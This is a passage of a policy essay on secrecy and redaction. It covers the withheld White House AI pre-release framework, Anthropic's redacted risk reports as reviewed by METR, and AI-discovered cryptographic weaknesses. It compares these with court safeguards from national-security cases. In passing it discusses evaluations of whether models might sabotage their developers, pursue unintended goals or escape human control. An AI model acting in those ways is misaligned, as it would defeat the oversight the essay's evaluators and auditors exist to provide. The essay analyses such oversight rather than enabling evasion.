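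Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the companies at the White House meeting agreed to the arrangement, but that much of the industry did not know which models it covered or who the trusted partners were. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (2026) still listed both questions as unanswered, along with whether developers could share models with foreign governments. More than two dozen organisations asked for the arrangement to be published, in a letter reported by the news site Semafor. The signatories of Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) range from the consumer group Public Citizen to the free-market R Street Institute.

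The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to federal records with listed exemptions. It sued on 1 September. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, argues on the organisation's behalf that the executive branch was deciding which companies could release products, without oversight from Congress or the public. The government had handed over 132 pages by 15 September. The AI researcher Gary Marcus published some of them in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026), where he qualified "partly" as "very partly".

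Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four categories:

- the text of the framework;
- the terms on which companies take part in the government's clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities;
- the documents naming the trusted partners;
- records showing the legal authority for the framework and the clearinghouse.

The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes a September agreement between the two sides, but on 30 October the government refused to release anything more. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the government had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and said it could not reasonably separate out any part for release.

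The government did have to list what it was withholding. This list, called a Vaughn index after a 1973 court case, describes each record and names the exemption that covers it. The list includes a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government cited Exemption 1, for properly classified information; Exemption 3, for information that another statute protects; and Exemption 5, for internal records such as drafts and legal advice.

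Exemption 5 fits the draft executive order from May, which the index also lists, better than it fits the framework. The exemption exists to protect documents like that draft, but American courts generally do not let agencies use it to hide a policy they have adopted, and the White House had gone through the completed framework with companies on 4 August. The government could reply that the July version was still a draft, or rely on Exemption 1 alone. It would then have to defend the claim that no sentence in the seven pages is safe to publish. The Act puts the burden of proof on the government and allows the judge to read the records in private, the same kind of closed review that exposed X's weak redactions.

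Disclosing the four categories would also carry different risks. A list of the firms with early access to models that are good at hacking would show spies which firms to target. The terms for sharing information about software flaws might reveal which flaws remain unfixed. But knowing which statute the government relies on wouldn't help an attacker, so withholding it can at most protect confidential legal advice.

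## What have AI developers withheld on security grounds?

Frontier developers were keeping technical details secret well before the White House withheld its framework. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report*, published in March 2023, covered the model's exam results at length but left out its size and architecture, the hardware and computing power behind it, the training data and the training method. OpenAI cited both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large models as reasons.

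Readers could not tell whether competition or safety explained each omission. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition mattered more at the time, but that he expected safety to matter more as models became more powerful. A company that fears competitors has less reason to show the details to anyone than one that fears misuse, which can still show them to people it trusts. OpenAI said it planned to share more with outside parties who could advise it on weighing both concerns against the scientific value of openness.

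AI companies have since become less open, according to the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Researchers at Stanford and other universities use it to score large AI companies out of 100 for what they disclose about their data, computing power and products. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in December 2025, though the researchers changed many of the questions in between, which may explain part of the drop. IBM scored 95 and xAI 14, so companies in the same business disagree widely about what they can safely publish. The index doesn't record why a company withholds something. To learn that, we need cases in which an outsider has read the full text.

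### Four questions about a redaction

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a California nonprofit that tests frontier models, has read several of Anthropic's risk reports in full and published reviews of them. This resembles the closed review in Mekić's case against X, except that here the company invites the reviewer.

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by sabotaging the company's work or its customers'. It gave METR both the full and the redacted version and asked it to comment publicly on four points, which METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists:

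- scope, meaning what kind of information Anthropic removed and how much;
- justification, meaning whether METR agreed with the reasons Anthropic gave in public;
- balance, meaning whether the redactions struck a reasonable compromise between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency;
- materiality, meaning whether any redaction affected METR's own disagreements with the report.

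METR found the redactions relatively small. Anthropic had removed details of how it filters training data, how it trains its models, how generations of its models differ and how far some internal research had progressed. It marked each redaction in the text, and METR confirmed this, so readers could be confident that nothing else had been removed. The Commission also asks platforms to mark their redactions, but nobody confirms to the public that they do.

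Anthropic gave two reasons for the redactions, preventing misuse and protecting commercially sensitive information. METR agreed that these reasons covered everything removed, and it found the redactions justified on balance. It thought that disclosure would, in each case, have done little for transparency or safety, or would have done harm. But the only effect of disclosure that METR specified was a plausible benefit to Anthropic's competitors. The review does not show how many redactions, if any, Anthropic could have defended on misuse grounds alone.

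METR considered only two redactions material. One hid an estimate of how much more effective computing power Anthropic had used to train Opus 4 than its predecessor, and the other hid details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. This information mattered because much of the argument rested on neither model being dramatically more capable than the one before it. METR recommended a summary, and Anthropic added to the public report that it had shared this information with METR. Readers learned what kind of evidence existed but still did not get the figures.

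### Evidence that Anthropic left out

Redactions at least show readers where something is missing. Early in 2026 METR read another of Anthropic's sabotage reports, on Claude Opus 4.6, including five passages redacted from the public version. It then reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in which Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. That section had no redactions, but it relied heavily on unpublished material, including internal tests, monitoring for signs of faster progress and a survey of 16 employees.

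METR looked at some of this material, but its May 2026 *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* states that METR did not review whether leaving it out was appropriate. A few redactions therefore received more scrutiny in 2025 than a much larger omission did a few months later.

The survey shows how such an omission can hide an error. Anthropic had reported that none of the 16 participants believed the model met the threshold, which was roughly that it could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had at first given answers that suggested otherwise, and Anthropic had followed up with them. METR learned from its correspondence with the company that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The accurate result was that 15 participants thought the model probably did not meet the threshold and one had not said.

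METR could also read the survey form. The most sceptical answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 45% ticked the same box as one who put it at 1%. METR found that the evidence in the original report did not adequately support the report's conclusion. It still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report, such as its own tests and the lack of reports that the model had automated any important field.

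Anthropic had the power to redact or veto METR's review but did neither. It let METR publish the wording of the survey question, which suggests that Anthropic could have published the wording itself without endangering anyone. METR expected the company to correct the miscount.

### The August report

In August 2026 Anthropic published another risk report, this time with redactions. Before publication, a Claude model checked the draft for over-redaction. Such a check is sensible because employees seldom get into trouble for redacting a harmless sentence, and software can check every redaction without tiring. But Anthropic made the model and ran the check, so it was judging its own redactions. Checking for needless redactions also does not establish whether the public report as a whole leaves the same impression as the private one.

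*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultancy's commentary, compares what Anthropic published with the private version, which METR read. Publicly, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private version, its central estimate was also just below a factor of two. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

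Readers of the public report therefore got a firmer statement than Anthropic gave its evaluator. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Publishing the doubt seems unlikely to have helped anyone train a model or build a weapon.

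Another team at METR reviewed what the same report said about misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, note that Anthropic could again have vetoed or redacted their text. Anthropic redacted nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions during its publication review. But they call their own review relatively lightweight because they worked only from the internal report.

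### What Anthropic removed in November

By then Anthropic had announced, in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. Instead, evaluators would see the material and publish their evidence and conclusions.

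The next month, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tested this arrangement in a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, while METR could tell readers that information had been redacted and whether the findings depended significantly on it. METR's rights correspond to scope and materiality, two of the four points from 2025, but not to justification or balance.

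METR reported that it could share its broadest conclusions, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for them. Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing their contents. METR added a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. The table is more helpful than redactions alone because readers can see which evidence persuaded METR, but they still cannot judge whether the redacted evidence should have.

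The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop research from accelerating further. Readers need that analysis to judge whether the trend will continue. He would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them in exchange for getting the report at all, and he thinks Congress should subpoena the full version.

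According to METR, Anthropic said the redactions aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The motive could be commercial, because the information would help rivals catch up, or it could be safety, because anyone who thinks AI is advancing too fast to control has grounds not to speed up other developers. The safety reading would fit Anthropic's public position, since Amodei had called on companies in September to "pace the frontier".

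On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report and the basis for the redactions. Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, Pip White (2026), replied on 4 December that the information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could accelerate other developers. White did not cite misuse or security as a reason. Anthropic declined to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work", and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

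Byrne (2026) answered the same day. He recognised the case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that a parliamentary committee could still see it in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December. He also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that frontier developers put competition above public safety.

Byrne's argument resembles the CJEU's in the Dun & Bradstreet case, that a company might still have to show a trade secret to whoever weighs the competing interests. Anthropic could object that every additional reader makes a leak more likely, and that a committee and its staff would be many readers. That would be a reason to choose a smaller group. One candidate is Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that, as White notes, already works with Anthropic on the security of its models.

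### Why the redactions grew

Earlier in the year, METR assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* stated that, except where noted, none of the four companies had redacted additional information that was important to the report's conclusions. But by November, a report on one of them was missing most of the best evidence.

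The change of subject probably explains much of this. The 2025 review examined whether a particular model was capable of sabotage and inclined towards it, which a company can address with test results that are of limited use to a competitor. The November assessment examined how fast a company was improving its models. According to the passage that Mowshowitz quotes, METR's evidence included measurements from training, the computing power spent in each area, test scores of internal models and forecasts for a future one, all of which competitors would want. If AI increasingly drives its own development, more of the evidence about risk will also reveal the source of a company's advantage, so a company that redacts for commercial reasons will hide more of what the public needs to know.

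Closed review is also less decisive here than it was in Amsterdam, where the judges who read X's internal notes had to decide whether a spam label would help a spammer. A few people can settle that by looking at the label. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain.

Ajeya Cotra had warned of this in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She thinks outside evaluators are valuable, but that it is too early to talk of verifying and auditing, because companies do not make standardised, checkable claims about risk. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether more powerful systems might try to escape human control. She argues that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgments. When experts disagree about what the evidence means,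 they usually make progress by criticising one another's reading of it, which they cannot do if only one team has seen it.

### The weaknesses that two companies would not name

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI withheld much more dangerous findings. They said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so companies cannot fix them by correcting a programming mistake and have to switch to a different method of encryption.

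The two companies did not name any algorithm and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They told the US government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Both are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned.

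Outsiders cannot test the claim. The blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that when researchers publish a complete attack, anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret keys. More subtle results are harder to check, even with a computer-verified proof, because experts still have to confirm that the proof states the right theorem. A government agency did some of this checking for the December findings. According to The Record, Britain's cybersecurity agency, which American officials had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use.

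Anthropic had been more open in the summer. Its *discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described two attacks that its researchers had found with a Claude model. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other worked on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither affected any system in use. Because Anthropic published these results when nobody could exploit them, its security reason for withholding an exploitable result in December is more credible.

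The item-by-item test that the Amsterdam courts applied to X gives a different answer for each thing the companies held back.

| Withheld | What an attacker would gain | What others lose |
|---|---|---|
| The methods | A way to attack systems still in use | Researchers cannot check or extend the result |
| The names of the algorithms | A place to search, and the knowledge that searching will pay off | Organisations cannot tell which of their systems to replace first |
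| The exact dates of discovery | Probably little, unless they reveal which model made the discovery and how quickly | The public cannot see how long companies and officials waited before warning anyone |

The case for withholding the methods is very strong, but the case for withholding the names of the affected systems is less clear. Two teams found weaknesses independently within months, which suggests that others could too, and the companies concede that laboratories outside the United States are doing such research. Secrecy therefore gives temporary protection while systems are repaired. Naming the systems would speed up repairs by showing a hospital, for example, which ones to fix first, but until the repairs were finished it would also help other teams find the weaknesses. The companies gave no separate reason for withholding the dates, and the general danger does not obviously justify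 it.

Vague warnings also do harm. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) describes two American notices from 2 December. The National Security Agency's own notice called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, while a statement it issued with two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings rattled markets. The joint statement did not tell bitcoin owners whether the flaws affected the branch of mathematics that bitcoin's transaction signatures depend on.

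The officials the companies consulted may also have mixed interests. The NSA protects American networks but also intercepts foreign communications, which unfixed weaknesses can make easier. There is no sign that this delayed the warning, and the agency publicly advised an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, which would fix the weakness for its targets too.

Neither company said when it would publish the rest. OpenAI set a useful precedent in 2019. That February it withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared malicious use. It released larger and larger versions while watching for abuse, and published the whole model in November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. The cryptographic findings could also be published eventually, since the methods will become much less dangerous once most organisations have replaced the affected algorithms. Even then,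 anyone who had stored old encrypted messages might be able to read them, so some details may need to stay secret for longer.

### Platforms and AI developers compared

AI developers resemble the platforms in some of these respects and differ sharply in others.

| | Platforms and similar companies | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Who is harmed by secrecy | The person who lost an account, a post or an income | Mostly the public, which cannot judge the risks; with the cryptographic findings, also anyone who runs an affected system |
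| Whether a disclosure can be undone | Often in part, by changing the threshold or the rule | No for an attack method; a training figure loses value as the technology moves on |
| How specific the stated danger is | Usually vague, though X was specific about exact times | Specific for cryptography, general for "could accelerate other AI developers" |
| Whether commercial and safety reasons are mixed | Often, as when Uber cited trade secrets and evasion together | Often, as in the GPT-4 report; the cryptography statement gives only safety reasons |
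| Who has seen the full material | Usually nobody outside, until a court or regulator demands it | Evaluators the company invited, and officials it chose to inform |

The best argument that AI secrecy is different begins with the number of people needed to do harm. When the marketplace explains its fraud flags, each fraudster who learns from the explanation adds a limited loss, and the marketplace can change its rules next month. An attack on widely used cryptography needs only one capable reader. Suppose that 10,000 people read the method and each has, independently, a one in 10,000 chance of turning it into an attack. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is

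1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%.

Publishing such a method is probably dangerous, even though no individual reader is, and a developer cannot undo it. The developer may therefore reasonably withhold the method even from honest people who would use it well.

This kind of secrecy also does less harm to honest people. A bank that hears about a weakness in its encryption can switch to the new standards without knowing how the attack works, while the camera seller cannot act on the words "suspicious activity". Anthropic also gave outsiders more access to its files than Uber or X did, and did so more willingly. It let METR see extensive internal data and publish a less reassuring view of the August report than Anthropic's own. Meta rarely sent Appeals Centre Europe even the post that led to a ban.

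Sceptics can reply that few of the redactions in this section concern anything like an attack method. Companies still decide for themselves what is sensitive, and they describe the danger so broadly that the description would fit almost anything they know. Nearly any technical fact about a successful developer "could accelerate other AI developers", just as X's warnings could have applied to nearly any information about any user. California's SB 53 calls for developers to justify their redactions, but a developer can truthfully cite both trade secrets and public safety, leaving readers to guess which one led to the redaction.

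The problems outsiders found when they got to see more also look similar. In Amsterdam, the judges uncovered outdated spam labels. METR found that Anthropic had miscounted a survey answer and that a doubt about the company's rate of progress was missing from the public version, and neither would have helped an attacker. This is a biased sample, because Anthropic would not have let METR publish anything truly dangerous, but it shows that some of what developers leave out is merely awkward for them.

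The sceptics' most serious point is that a company's weak secrecy claim may never come before a judge. The drivers and Mekić could take a refusal to court, but an evaluator reads only what the company agrees to show it and publishes only what the company agrees to release.

The argument about irreversible harm justifies withholding the cryptographic methods, but not the November redactions, because the reason Anthropic gave Parliament for those was commercial. Anthropic could argue instead that speeding up its rivals is itself dangerous, and many people who worry about the pace of AI would agree. It would then have to explain how giving a parliamentary committee a confidential copy would speed up those rivals.

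## Which safeguards keep exceptions narrow?

Governments asked courts to trust secret evidence long before Uber or Anthropic asked people to trust theirs. Secrecy is easiest to justify in national security, so it is hard to argue that a safeguard judges have applied to terrorism suspects is too risky for a marketplace. National security cases help show how well eight safeguards work and how organisations get round them.

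### Proof of harm for each item

The CJEU's *ZZ v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2013) concerned a French-Algerian man who had lived lawfully in Britain for 15 years. In 2005, while he was in Algeria, the British government cancelled his right of residence. A year later it refused him entry on grounds of public security and kept most of its case secret from him. The EU directive on free movement requires governments to state the grounds for such a refusal "precisely and in full" unless this would harm state security.

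The CJEU held that the government had to prove that disclosure would compromise security. A court could not presume the government's reasons for secrecy were valid, and had to examine the facts and the law independently. The directive also forbids governments to invoke public security "to serve economic ends". A similar rule would make sense for companies, which often cite security and trade secrets together.

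The Dutch data protection authority wants to apply much the same test to automated decisions. PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) describes its draft guidance from April. A concrete and demonstrable risk that people will manipulate a system may justify a shorter explanation, but the organisation must still give one. A general concern about economic interests is not enough. The organisation must also say that it has left something out and why, and tell the person how to complain. The authority planned to publish the final version later in the year, according to the notice for its workshop, CPDP's *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*.

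In Mekić's case against X, this kind of test forced the company to disclose five of the seven kinds of material it had blacked out. An organisation can try to defeat the test by claiming the same plausible harm for every item. It can also argue that harmless facts become dangerous in combination, so a court should ask which combination would cause the harm.

### Closed review

Exceptions stay narrow only if someone checks the proof offered for them, and in *United States v. Reynolds* the judges did not. In 1948 a B-29 bomber crashed in Georgia while testing secret electronic equipment. The widows of three civilians on board sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Air Force refused to show it even to the trial judge, so the lower courts ruled for the widows.

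The Supreme Court reversed that result six to three on 9 March 1953. The ABA Journal quotes Chief Justice Vinson as finding a "reasonable danger" that the report would mention the equipment. The court accepted this without reading the report. The widows then settled for $170,000 in total, according to the ABA Journal's *A state secrets doctrine is born on March 9, 1953*.

The report, which the Air Force declassified in 1996, contained little about the mission but showed that poor maintenance had caused the engine fire. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press notes that the papers mentioned "secret electronic gear" but gave no details, so a judge could have covered those words and given the widows the rest. The constitutional scholar Louis Fisher argues in *Examining the State Secrets Privilege* that the government misled the courts. The families failed to have the case reopened,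 and a court later found no fraud. Even if every official acted in good faith, the Supreme Court had protected a report that mainly embarrassed the Air Force. American governments have since relied on the same privilege in hundreds of cases.

Closed review would probably have helped the widows, whose dispute was about what a document contained, but it is much weaker when the dispute is about what a person did. In *Latif v. Holder* (US District Court for the District of Oregon, 2014), thirteen people challenged the American No-Fly List, which bars suspected terrorists from commercial flights. If a traveller went to court, the government showed its file to the judges but not to the traveller. A judge could notice that the evidence was weak, but couldn't know that the file confused two people with similar names, or that a suspicious trip had an innocent explanation.

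Britain tried to solve this problem with special advocates, lawyers who see the secret material and argue against the government on the excluded person's behalf. Two of them represented ZZ. They could attend the closed hearings and cross-examine witnesses, but once they had seen the secret evidence they needed the tribunal's permission to discuss the case with him, which made it hard to ask him for an alibi.

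A reviewer must also be independent of whoever wants the secrecy or the data. The CJEU dealt with this in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a Belgian challenge to the EU's system for screening air passengers. Airlines send booking data to a national passenger information unit, which looks for possible terrorists and serious criminals. After six months, the law requires a court or another authority to approve the release of a passenger's full record. Belgium had given that power to the unit itself. The CJEU held that the approving body must be a third party, free from outside influence.

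### Who chooses and pays the reviewer?

METR is a separate organisation, but it reviews Anthropic's reports on terms the company sets. In 2025 those terms included judging whether the redactions were justified, but in November 2026 they did not. An invited reviewer can lose powers without any change in the law.

Compulsory audits would strengthen reviewers' position. The December 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act included a yearly audit requirement. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Miles Brundage and colleagues (2026) propose audits that rely on secure access to companies' non-public information. They describe four levels of assurance, from time-limited checks to continuous verification that should still work if the developer tries to deceive the auditor.

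An auditor paid by the developer has a reason to be lenient. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on reducing this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. The auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true levels were typically higher. For some factories, the researchers then assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their measurements repeated. These auditors reported more truthfully, and their factories reduced their pollution.

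AI developers could likewise pay into a fund from which a regulator hires and assigns auditors. The comparison is imperfect because an inspector can remeasure a chimney's emissions, whereas two competent people may disagree about whether a redaction is justified. Far fewer people can also audit a frontier developer than can test a chimney.

Each additional reader also makes a leak more likely, but the harm a leak would do depends on the material. The Oregon judge privately read the government's criteria for the No-Fly List, and her published opinion does not reveal them. Auditors can read documents at the developer's offices and leave without copies. Even that might be too risky for a working attack on widely used cryptography, unless the readers were limited to a small group of specialists, whereas leaking the wording of an employee survey would do almost no harm.

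### The essence of the grounds

The CJEU's most important ruling in ZZ's case was that he must "in any event" learn the essence of the grounds against him. The government could keep evidence secret if disclosing it would endanger an informant or reveal a method of investigation, but it could not hide the accusation. When the case returned to Britain, the Court of Appeal applied this rule and held that confidentiality could not justify withholding the essence, according to WLR Daily's *ZZ (France) v Secretary of State for the Home Department (No 2)* (2014).

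In ZZ's first appeal, the British tribunal told him some of the allegations against him, including stays in Italy and Belgium, contacts with certain people and possession of large sums of money. It found his evidence on these credible to some extent, but still concluded that he had belonged to a terrorist network, for reasons it gave only in a closed judgment. He could answer only the accusations he knew about, and the tribunal acknowledged that these did not concern "the critical issues".

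The people who challenged the No-Fly List had even less information. Ayman Latif, a former Marine, was living in Egypt when an airline refused to let him board a flight home in April 2010. He missed the medical evaluations he needed to keep his disability benefits and lost $899 a month. Raymond Knaeble, an Army veteran stranded in Colombia, spent 12 days travelling to the United States by other routes. All thirteen plaintiffs used the official complaints procedure and received letters that neither confirmed nor denied that they were on the list. This secrecy protected little in Latif's case, since FBI agents had already told him he was on it.

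Judge Anna Brown ruled for the plaintiffs in June 2014. The advocacy site Papers, Please! (2014) read the ruling as requiring the government to tell them whether they were on the no-fly list, summarise the reasons and let them respond. That October the government told seven of the thirteen that they were not on it. It then defended a new procedure in *Latif*, promising in the *Defendants' Cross-Motion for Summary Judgment* (2015) to disclose information "where possible". In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld this procedure for the plaintiffs who were still listed.

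The American procedure requires the government to give a listed person reasons only "where possible", so it may give none if it considers them all too sensitive. The European rule requires some reasons "in any event", which can force a government to choose between exposing an informant and admitting someone it believes to be dangerous. This is a serious objection to the European rule, especially when disclosing a fact would identify the only person who could have known it. The objection applies much less to companies. A marketplace that cannot explain closing an account without revealing a detection method can keep watching the account or delay its payouts until it has evidence it can describe.

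An organisation can also satisfy the rule in name only by making the essence very short. A practical test is whether the accused person could tell from it what evidence would help. The camera seller would not know what to send in response to "suspicious activity", but she could answer "three deposits that do not match your declared income" with the receipts for her lenses.

In the air-passenger case, the CJEU also held that passengers need not see the screening software's criteria during the administrative procedure, but must understand how they work well enough to decide whether to sue. If they do sue, the court must be able to examine everything, including the criteria and how the programs use them. The passengers must be able to do so too, except where state security is under threat.

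### Marked redactions and a preserved original

Readers can challenge a gap only if they know it exists. The British tribunal's rules are unusually strict about redactions. If the government, for any reason other than legal privilege, blacks out part of the secret material it gives a special advocate, it must file the unredacted text with the tribunal and explain each redaction. The tribunal then decides what the government may black out. California's SB 53 does not provide for this kind of outside review of redactions.

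Preserving the original makes later correction possible. The Reynolds families could compare the Air Force's claims with the accident report because the report still existed. Under a five-year rule like SB 53's, the Air Force could have destroyed the report by the end of 1953, and nobody could have shown what the Supreme Court had protected.

In the passenger case, the CJEU similarly required the screening units to document all their processing, including the human reviews, so that others could check whether it was lawful. Uber had no such records to show when it defended its driver bans on appeal.

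Marking works best if someone who has seen the original confirms that the public version shows every gap, as METR did for Anthropic's 2025 report. But an organisation can avoid a visible redaction by leaving an embarrassing fact out of the original document, and a five-year retention rule then preserves only the incomplete version. The special tribunal partly addresses this too, because the government must file any material it knows of that helps the other side, even if it does not want to rely on it. Neither SB 53 nor the Digital Services Act includes such a duty in its redaction rules.

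### A human with real power to reverse

In 2018 and 2019, staff reviewed people identified by the EU's automated air passenger screening and found that at least five out of six of those they checked were wrong matches, according to a European Commission working document cited by the CJEU. The court allowed the screening to continue, but held that its suitability essentially depended on the human check working properly.

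The judges therefore required that staff have clear and objective criteria for deciding whether a match points to a real suspicion, and that they look for discrimination as well as mistakes. Staff may not pass a match to the police unless their review supports a reasonable suspicion. If the reviewer's conclusion differs from the software's result, the authorities must prefer the reviewer's conclusion.

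The CJEU also ruled out self-learning systems that change their own criteria without human review. A reviewer might be unable to find out why such a system produced a match, and so could not check it. The ruling interprets one directive on passenger data and does not bind marketplaces. A model that engineers train once and then leave unchanged might also fall outside its wording, although it can be just as hard to understand.

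A reviewer may have the formal power to overrule the software but rarely use it. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation text from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), describes a handbook for employment offices in Poland that warned staff that the system recorded every change they made. Staff feared punishment for mistakes and seldom departed from the algorithm's result. The text also gives the example of a manager who sees that a performance alert concerns the wrong employee but has never learned how to correct it.

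The Dutch authority recommends counting how often reviewers reject the software's result, but a reviewer who agrees 99% of the time may be working with excellent software or may not be reading the files. The authority therefore also suggests planting errors that a careful reviewer should catch, and mixing in randomly chosen people whom the software did not select. A marketplace could add 100 accounts it knows to be honest to the queue for closure. If its staff closed 90 of them, it would know that the review was failing without having revealed anything to fraudsters.

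Such tests need the organisation's cooperation. An employer can still set daily quotas that leave only seconds for each case, or hint that too many reversals are bad for business. The authority published its final guidance in July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). Its fine against Uber a year later concerned decisions with no human review at all, so it gives little indication of how strictly the authority will treat weak human review. People also need to know they can ask for human review. In an April 2026 survey, nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know this, PPC Land reports.

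### Published error and appeal rates

Error rates are among the safest facts an organisation can publish about a security system. The five-out-of-six figure helped the judges assess the screening system, and publishing it gave terrorists no information about how to avoid selection. The same was true of the British figures on housing benefit checks.

Appeal rates are easier to collect than error rates but less informative, and an organisation can lower its own by making appeals harder. A usable error rate requires independent checks on a random sample of decisions.

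The sample need not be large. Suppose a platform picks 1,000 flagged accounts at random and investigators find that 840 belong to innocent people. The margin of error at the usual 95% confidence level is

1.96 × √(0.84 × 0.16 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.023,

so the true share of innocent people among all flagged accounts is probably between about 82% and 86%. This holds whether the platform flagged 50,000 accounts or five million. If each investigation took two hours, the whole exercise would take 2,000 hours, a little more than one employee's working year.

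Publishing an error rate doesn't oblige anyone to reduce it. The CJEU accepted the passenger system despite its high error rate, partly because the system had also identified real suspects, but the court required the units to review their criteria regularly to reduce false matches. Published rates have more effect when a regulator attaches a consequence, such as suspending automatic closures once the error rate passes a set level.

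### Expiry dates

The public learned what was in the Reynolds report without anyone having to win a lawsuit. The report was classified "Restricted", the lowest grade, and the Air Force routinely declassified it when the time limit expired in 1996, according to The New York Review of Books. But that was 48 years after the crash, long after the widows had settled.

Time limits can also apply to collecting and keeping data. The CJEU held that the EU could not keep every air passenger's data for five years. According to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C-817/19*, authorities may keep the data after the first six months only where there is objective evidence of a risk. A country may extend the screening to all flights within the EU only while it faces a genuine and present or foreseeable terrorist threat. Otherwise it must choose particular routes or airports and review that choice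 regularly.

It often makes more sense for secrecy to end after a particular event than after a fixed number of years, because some secrets stay sensitive much longer than others. X's spam labels lost most of their value to spammers once its filters changed, whereas a method for breaking old encryption may stay dangerous for decades. A platform could release a label when it retires the filter behind it, and a developer could publish the details of a jailbreak once it has fixed the weakness. SB 53's open-ended secrecy for incident reports could also end after a specified event.

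Renewal is the easiest way to get around an expiry date on secrecy. A rule can make renewal harder by requiring a new justification each time and letting the secrecy lapse if nobody supplies one.

### A cost for overclaiming

Under the lower courts' rulings in Reynolds, the government could withhold its report, but it would then lose the case. The Supreme Court's 1953 decision let the government withhold the report without that consequence. A default decision by Appeals Centre Europe works like the lower courts' approach, except that platforms can ignore it.

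The CJEU adopted a more precise version in ZZ. If a court finds that security does not justify withholding certain grounds or evidence, the government must either disclose them or have the case decided without them. The more important the material, the more withholding it weakens the government's case, so nobody has to calculate a fine. Kifid similarly treated Bunq's suspicions as unproven when the bank would not substantiate them.

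This works only against an organisation that needs the hidden material to win. A developer that leaves an unfavourable test result out of a risk report would benefit if everyone ignored that result. Under its rules, the British tribunal can also order the government to concede a point if it refuses to hand over material on that point that might help the other side. A regulator could likewise assume the worst about a risk when a developer withholds the evidence from everyone, including an independent reviewer.

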